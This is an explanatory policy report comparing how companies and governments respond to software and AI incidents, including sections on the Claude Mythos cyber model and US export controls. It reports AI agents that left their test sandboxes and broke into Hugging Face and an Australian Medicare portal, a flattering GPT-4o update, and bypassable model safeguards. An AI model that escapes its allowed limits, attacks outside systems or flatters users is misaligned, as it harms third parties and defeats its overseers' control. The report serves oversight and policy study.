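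Biological misuse is harder to prepare for because the goal is unknown until someone chooses a pathogen. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use an advanced AI model. An article in Lawfare therefore argues for building drug factories and emergency approval procedures in advance and testing them regularly. This would shorten manufacturing and review, but vaccine trials would still have to wait for infections, and even at Warp Speed's pace a vaccine would arrive 11 months after scientists had read the genome.

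Companies that make DNA to order can act sooner by checking each sequence against a list of known dangers. In late 2025, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. Researchers know what better screening needs to achieve and can test it on the redesigned sequences. But no federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate their models for biological risk before release, so developers have no official standard that their safeguards must meet.

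Finding someone willing to pay is the hardest condition to meet before any harm has occurred. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the original programme for being reactive, temporary and specific to COVID-19. After the first vaccines, the programme turned from research to buying and distributing doses. Software repair on Patchlight's schedule would have needed funding early. Even if the government had started the repair programme on the day IFP proposed it, less than a quarter of its three years would have passed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

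## Company and government responses to software and AI incidents

Incidents since 2021 only partly support the view that AI developers would contain a dangerous new ability long before a government could. Some people expect this because a company can often change the software it runs within hours, without anyone's permission. Companies have withdrawn or switched off their own products very quickly. But they have taken weeks to notice harm outside their own systems and to tell the people affected, and some of their customers have needed days or even years to install repairs.

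### Log4Shell

Log4j is free software that records what a computer system does. Developers have built it into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major incidents for the US government. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a serious flaw in it, later known as Log4Shell. The volunteers who maintain Log4j published a fix on December 10, 16 days after the report and just as attackers began using the flaw widely. That fix was incomplete, and the volunteers released three more versions by December 28.

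On December 17, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive giving federal civilian agencies until December 23 to repair or disconnect vulnerable internet-facing systems. CISA acted a week after the volunteers, but unlike them, it could require others to install the fix. It could act within a week because an existing law let it give such orders to agencies, though it had no similar power over private companies.

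Most of the work was in the rollout. Log4j was often built into other companies' products, so many owners did not know they had it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about what 16 people work in a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and forecast in July 2022 that unpatched copies would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". If so, the rollout will take more than 200 times as long as the first fix did.

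The board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than experts feared, though nobody was collecting complete figures. The hurried repairs may have helped limit the attacks. A slow rollout is also less dangerous if the most exposed systems are fixed first, as CISA's directive required.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the GPT-4o update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

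Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for the rest. Many of those crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. CrowdStrike said more than 97 percent of its Windows software was running again by July 25, six days after the outage. Delta Air Lines, one of the worst-affected customers, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

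CrowdStrike could withdraw the faulty update quickly because it had a direct connection to its customers' computers, but that connection had also let it spread the fault to millions of them in just over an hour. It later promised to release such updates in stages, which makes urgent repairs slightly slower but gives the company a chance to catch a mistake while few computers have it.

OpenAI had an easier task in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described bad ideas. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, tried to correct it with new instructions late on April 27, and started restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. Customers did not have to install anything because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

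The response looks slower when measured from the first sign of trouble. OpenAI admitted in May that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. It released the model anyway because tests with ordinary users were encouraging. People tend to rate flattery highly, so a company that relies on their ratings may mistake this fault for an improvement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

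In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models worked as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. Some of them got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

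Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the government's actions come from news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| July 10–13 | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
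| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| August 10 | California legislators hold a hearing |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
| September 30 | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
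| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. The public broadcaster KQED reported that this happened days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. By the time OpenAI noticed, someone had also alerted the FBI, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

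OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert and disclosed the incident two days later. It then locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI chose this costly halt voluntarily, and a US agency would have struggled to order it without a new law.

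But almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the alert on July 19. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier activity was, so OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. OpenAI says its usual monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not turned this on for these tests. This delay is part of s, the time before anyone recognises the crisis, in the formula for arriving in time, so working faster after July 19 could not have shortened it.

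OpenAI has since given its staff a rule for the most severe alerts. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets out in advance who may stop a test and on what evidence, so staff don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

California took much longer, with Attorney General Rob Bonta suing OpenAI 118 days after the company's disclosure. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to change the company's practices. Unless the court counts a very large number of violations, the order would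 matter much more than the penalties. By early December, the court had not ruled on either request.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 19, 2026, local time. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

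According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing billions of past tests and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, four weeks later, on September 10.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's main cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Citing the Guardian, the Bot Mutiny blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

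Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His own government had lost more than a week, far less than the 83 days that passed before OpenAI's email. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident also strengthened its case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

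OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents the day after making the connection, but it waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A thorough investigation is a good reason for some delay, but OpenAI shared preliminary findings about Hugging Face when its investigation had barely begun. Hugging Face had already announced that break-in, whereas nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the one in Australia. Outside attention may explain why OpenAI disclosed one sooner than the other, though two cases are too few to prove it.

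### Why companies are faster

The first responses to each incident compare as follows:

| Incident | First response by a company or developer | First formal response by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, 2021 | A fix on the day the flaw became widely known | CISA directive 7 days later |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Withdrew the update after 78 minutes | US inquiry into Delta's treatment of passengers after 4 days |
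| GPT-4o, 2025 | Started restoring the old version 4 days after the release began | No order before the company acted |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face stopped the attack within days | California hearing 20 days after OpenAI's disclosure, lawsuit after 118 |
| Medicare, 2026 | OpenAI sent an email 83 days after the breach | Services Australia confirmed the flaw 5 days after the email |

Companies responded faster than governments in every case except the last, but their tasks were mostly easier. A company can withdraw an update with a few commands once it decides to, whereas a lawsuit requires evidence that will stand up in court. Governments have also acted quickly when they only had to stop something. Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and US officials cleared the country's airspace in a few hours.

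A company that switches off its own product easily meets the conditions that make a stop order work. It already has the authority, knows who has to act and can check the result on its own machines. It also does not have to give anyone a hearing or explain the decision to a court. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic only had to instruct its own staff, while a regulator would have had to define which evaluations it meant and find a law that covered them.

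Stopping is also easier before anyone depends on the product. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become a US standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and nobody had to replace it because it had not been deployed. A method already in use can take decades to remove. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, once a standard way to check that nobody has altered a file. In 2022, the US standards agency said users should phase it out by the end of 2030.

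Companies can also reverse their decisions centrally, so acting on weak evidence is less risky for them. OpenAI could have restored the new version of GPT-4o within a day if the complaints had proved exaggerated. For the same reason, a company can quietly end a self-imposed pause. OpenAI chose the terms of its training pause and decided when to resume, while the FAA had to publish its reasons before it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again.

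### Where the advantage ends

Companies lose most of this speed when the affected computers belong to someone else. CrowdStrike could not send technicians to 8.5 million machines, and the people who maintain Log4j don't know who uses it. Maintainers have likewise repaired only a small share of the software flaws reported to them by Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding such flaws with AI. In these cases a company depends on others to build and roll out the fix, just as a government does with its programmes.

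Commercial interests can also delay disclosure. A company that admits an incident may lose customers and face lawsuits, and it usually knows far more about the incident than outsiders do. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state has an interest in making this look bad, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor or still under investigation. But outsiders cannot check which were minor, because OpenAI decides what to publish.

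Outside investigators do not fully solve this problem if the company sets their terms. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to records of the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Their report could therefore explain the agents' actions much better than OpenAI's slow reaction.

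Self-interest can also favour openness. OpenAI published its account of the break-in, including the early signs it had missed, although no regulator had forced it to. Shortly before, it had asked California to strengthen the state's AI safety law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company under heavy criticism has less to lose from a stricter rule, especially one that would make its competitors disclose their incidents too.

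### What reporting deadlines change

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to make an initial report. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice linked to the act, a first report is due within 2 days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 days for some other harms.

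The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of what such deadlines can achieve. Suppose that each rule had covered it and that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, the date by which it had made a record:

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | September 10 | 83 |
| California, 15 days | August 27 | 69 |
| EU code, 5 days | August 17 | 59 |
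| New York, 72 hours | August 15 | 57 |

Even the shortest deadline would have saved only 26 of the 83 days, because the deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took about 54 days to do that. An even shorter deadline would not help much more. Better monitoring would, but a company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents that it has to report. A law that sets deadlines but doesn't require monitoring could therefore discourage companies from monitoring closely.

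Each law also sends reports to its own authorities, so Australia would have learned of the breach only if one of them had passed the news on. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that California's reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's emergency office publishes only an anonymised summary once a year. In the Hugging Face case, the deadlines would not have affected the announcement, because OpenAI made it one day after linking its agents to the attack.

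California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. An official from the emergency office told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law is so narrow. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

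A developer may not know whether an incident meets that definition until it has investigated, and the law was supposed to produce the kind of information such an investigation yields. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. If the state hears only about disasters, it will learn little that isn't already public.

Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition to include unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. They would also cover models used only inside a company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest that companies file a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have warned Australia in August and still taken until September to finish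 its investigation.

Faster reports would help only if officials could act on them. The think tank The Future Society points out that the United States has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Services Australia had a warning, a description of the flaw and an offer of a briefing from OpenAI, but its staff still took five days to confirm the problem, even with a security team that knew the system. California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but it doesn't run the models or the computers the models might attack.

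## The US response to Claude Mythos, April to December 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from general release but gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before similar models spread. The episode is the most direct test so far of how a government responds to an AI capability jump. US officials warned the heads of large banks the same day, and in June a government letter led Anthropic to switch off two newer models within hours. But the government took 98 days to open a clearinghouse for software flaws, and in November very few of the flaws Anthropic had reported were marked as fixed.

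| Date in 2026 | Days since April 7 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; the Treasury and the Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs |
| May 21 | 44 | The White House calls off the signing of an executive order |
| June 2 | 56 | President Donald Trump signs the order |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| June 12 | 66 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic disables both models |
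| June 26 | 80 | Approved organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | 84 | The controls end |
| July 14 | 98 | The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opens |
| August | 116–146 | Officials finalise a framework for testing new models |
| September 10 | 156 | The framework is still unpublished |
| October 4 | 180 | Trump announces a task force on superintelligence |
| November 4 | 211 | The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
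| December 5 | 242 | Anthropic and OpenAI respond publicly to a dispute over cryptography research |

Counting from April 7 leaves out some earlier preparation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already used the model for several weeks, and the company had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials. These officials therefore lost almost no time recognizing the problem, whereas in most of the earlier cases people in government had to work out for themselves that something was wrong.

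### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed a large improvement in both skills. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting a problem.

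Britain's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, but a newer version completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Neither simulated network had active defenders, so the results mainly show what the model could do against small, poorly protected organisations.

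Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

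The index mostly measures exploit writing, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, so defenders were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI scanners, which had apparently found most of the detectable flaws.

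### What smaller models could find

The security company AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding flaws, tested how much of this work needed Mythos Preview. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that eight small or cheap models were given the section of code containing one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the full problem, while another classified the code as safe.

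Fort had already done much of the searching by choosing the right section. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep reported that it gave several models the whole file and none found the flaw. When given only the relevant function, they came closer but were still unreliable. Semgrep argued that AISLE's prompts had described the flaw so precisely that they gave away the answer.

Fort accepts that the experiment does not show small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided. He also published a follow-up that weakened his case. At a reader's suggestion, AISLE showed six of the models the repaired code three times each, and only one model correctly called it safe every time. Three reported a flaw in every run, and a tool that did this could send maintainers large numbers of false reports.

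The small models also failed to reproduce the cleverest part of the FreeBSD attack. The flaw let an attacker send only about 300 bytes at a time, but the attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. Some of the small models suggested other ways around the limit, but nobody tested whether these would work.

Some of the danger existed before April 7, because a skilled team could already find many flaws with cheap models. Defenders had more warning about those flaws than a count from April suggests, but had used little of it. The sudden change was in how often a model could turn a flaw into a working attack with little human help.

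### The warning to the banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury on April 7. They wanted the banks to know about the new risk and protect their systems. The timing was partly lucky because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Canada's central bank met large Canadian lenders three days later.

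The meeting could happen immediately because it required no new law, money or equipment. It also left the banks to decide what to do next. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* notes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers later break into one of the banks, its directors may have to show that they took the warning seriously, with no record of what it said. The article recommends that officials give each bank a confidential summary within a set time, which would slow them very little.

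Energy companies and hospitals had no equivalent meeting that day, though they run much of the same software. The Treasury and the Fed worked closely with a handful of large banks and could reach them in an afternoon. Gathering thousands of hospitals and water companies would have been much harder, and many could not have afforded to act on the warning.

### Switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two stronger models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Amazon then told the government that the safeguards could be bypassed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

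On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Stop orders can take effect quickly when one company controls the activity, and Anthropic could comply with this one from its own servers.

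The government used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies selling to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Because that law was already in place, officials did not need a vote in Congress.

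Officials also skipped review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally help decide on export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that a letter of this kind did not need their approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. Leaving out the other departments saved time, but it removed the people most likely to ask how the letter would affect allies and American defenders.

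#### Whether the order was legal

Lawyers disagreed about whether using an AI model counts as an export. A user gets answers over the internet but never receives the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an export under the existing rules requires someone to release the technology itself, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules.

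The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though an expert could partly reconstruct the code. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself had complained about this. But it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should count for more than the possibility of reconstructing source code.

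Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes two further problems. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software was generally not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to change this. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in some countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to people from every country.

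A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, when the models had been offline for 11 days. The US government got what it wanted before a court could examine its legal argument, as the German government did when it ordered the Biblis reactor to close in 2011.

#### Whether it was necessary

If people could easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards, attackers would have gained a much stronger tool than they had before. Critics of the order could cite Anthropic's report that, in its own tests, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as writing exploits. But that comparison matters less because the public had never had access to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is the better comparison, and Epoch rated it well below Mythos Preview.

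The argument therefore depends on how serious the bypass was, and the government gave the public no evidence of that when it acted. A short suspension while officials checked was defensible, but 18 days is harder to justify without that evidence, particularly since the government could have asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5's safeguards while vetted defenders kept using Mythos 5.

Defenders lost access along with everyone else. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic said the government had approved American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. These organisations had gone two weeks without the model. Fable 5 stayed offline until the controls ended on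 June 30.

Members of both parties criticised the department at Kessler's hearing in July. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to all companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The department could have answered that suspicion by publishing the standard it had applied.

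### An executive order, shelved and signed

The White House had planned a more orderly process. It invited the heads of large AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary testing could turn into compulsory licensing and help China catch up. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead.

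Days earlier, more than 60 of Trump's political allies had asked for compulsory testing, but the order he signed on June 2 did not require it. Pompilio (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to the draft leaked in May. The period of early government access to new models may have been shortened. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote of a 90-day window when they discussed the draft, while the final order allowed up to 30 days.

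The delay lasted 12 days, a short time compared with the 44 days officials had spent before it. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried about the lack of a settled process. On May 26 they warned that without one, a White House under pressure in an emergency would improvise an indiscriminate response. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their own networks and set up the clearinghouse. They had 60 days to design secret tests of models' cyber abilities and a framework for early access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

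According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some of these tasks resembled ones in President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump had cancelled on his first day back in office. Agencies were therefore partly returning to work the government had dropped. The research service also noted that Trump's order came with no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

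### Gold Eagle

AI tools can report the same flaw to the same volunteer dozens of times, and they can find far more flaws than people can check. A clearinghouse is supposed to collect the reports, remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and pass on the most urgent first. The order made the Treasury responsible for creating one by July 2.

The government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline and 42 days after the order. It said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws from several industries. This is fast for a new public service, and it was possible because much of the system already existed. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle sorts the reports and sends selected ones to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020. The centre behind VINCE has coordinated the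 disclosure of software flaws since 1988. VINCE already had working contacts with software companies and a method for ranking flaws, and the Treasury could not have built either in six weeks.

Gold Eagle began to work in practice later than its launch date suggests. On July 29, more than two weeks after the launch, the government still had not told companies how to take part, how it would choose priorities or who would see the information they sent. A company needs to know these things when deciding whether to reveal an unrepaired weakness in its own product. The main law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire on September 30, and it had already lapsed several times since the previous autumn. Congress could have removed that worry with a simple long-term extension.

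Gold Eagle also cannot repair software itself, although officials promised a "wartime footing" and repairs at unprecedented speed. The clearinghouse mainly decides where a report goes and how urgent it is. The software's maintainers still have to write the fix, and its users have to install it.

### Directives, hiring and the testing framework

Setting the order's other deadlines was easier than turning them into protection. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was supposed to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies by July 2, but at the end of July the law firm K&L Gates was still advising companies to watch for forthcoming directives. CISA moved much faster against the Log4Shell vulnerability in 2021, when it knew exactly what to fix. The task in 2026 was vaguer because officials had to prepare federal networks for thousands of flaws that nobody had yet described publicly.

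The order gave the government's personnel office until August 1 to expand the ways agencies can recruit cybersecurity specialists. It set no number of recruits, so the office could meet the deadline without any new specialist starting work. In 2002, by contrast, the airport security agency was working to a one-year deadline to put screeners in every commercial airport. New ways of recruiting may help eventually, but agencies still have to compete with private employers for the same people and pay them from existing budgets.

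Officials finalised the testing framework in August, around the August 1 deadline, but had not published it by September 10. Companies needed to know what the government would ask for and how long it would take, though some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed description of the tests could help developers or attackers get round them. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is powerful enough to be covered, give the government early access, and agree with officials on which trusted organisations should receive the model next.

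The government had begun working this way before the framework existed. At the government's request, a second AI developer released new models on June 26 to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the government, Mayer Brown reported. The developer called this a short-term step. OpenAI complained that government reviews of its model were not sustainable in their current form. Companies therefore faced many of the delays of a testing system without knowing its rules.

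Participation is voluntary, so a developer could refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. The June shutdown probably made the framework more effective by showing that this threat was real. It also made the framework less voluntary than its text suggests, and a company can't easily challenge an informal threat in court.

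### The repairs

Anthropic predicted in April that securing the world's critical software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. In November the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the total had been fixed after seven months. At that pace, maintainers would need more than 13 years to fix the rest.

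That projection is too pessimistic if maintainers are still getting organised, and many of the reports may have been recent. Maintainers may also have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and they probably repaired the most dangerous ones first. VulnCheck's review criticised the programme, but the figures came from Anthropic's own records. Even if the true number of repairs were five times the recorded number, most of the flaws would still be open.

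Anthropic could immediately provide the computing time needed to find flaws with Mythos Preview, but repairing a flaw requires somebody who understands the program to confirm the problem, write a correction and check that nothing else breaks. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Defenders can also use the model to write repairs, but the imbalance still resembles the early neglect of local clinics in Operation Warp Speed.

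Repairs could be quick when enough people worked on a few flaws. Maintainers had already fixed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws when Anthropic announced them, as well as a set of Linux flaws that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. Large companies could also assign their own staff to repairs. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, that AI models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (practice attacks) in under three weeks.

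On October 6, 182 days after the first announcement, Anthropic began letting qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of less restricted access to its most capable models. This wider access should lead to more repairs, but it will also produce more reports for the same maintainers. A flaw marked as fixed can also remain dangerous for years on computers whose owners have not installed the update.

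### When open-weight models caught up

Defenders begin to run out of time for repairs when attackers can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. In July the best open-weight models were still clearly weaker. On "The Last Ones", Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, five fewer than Mythos Preview in its first test. It finished once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview. The gap was larger than five steps may suggest because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

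Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. British and American testers tested it on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code (UK AISI / CAISI). It never gained the ability to run any program it chose, the most serious result. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 111 days after the Mythos announcement.

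The gap then closed quickly. By the end of September, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Its estimated lag of six to seven months would probably put it slightly below Mythos Preview.

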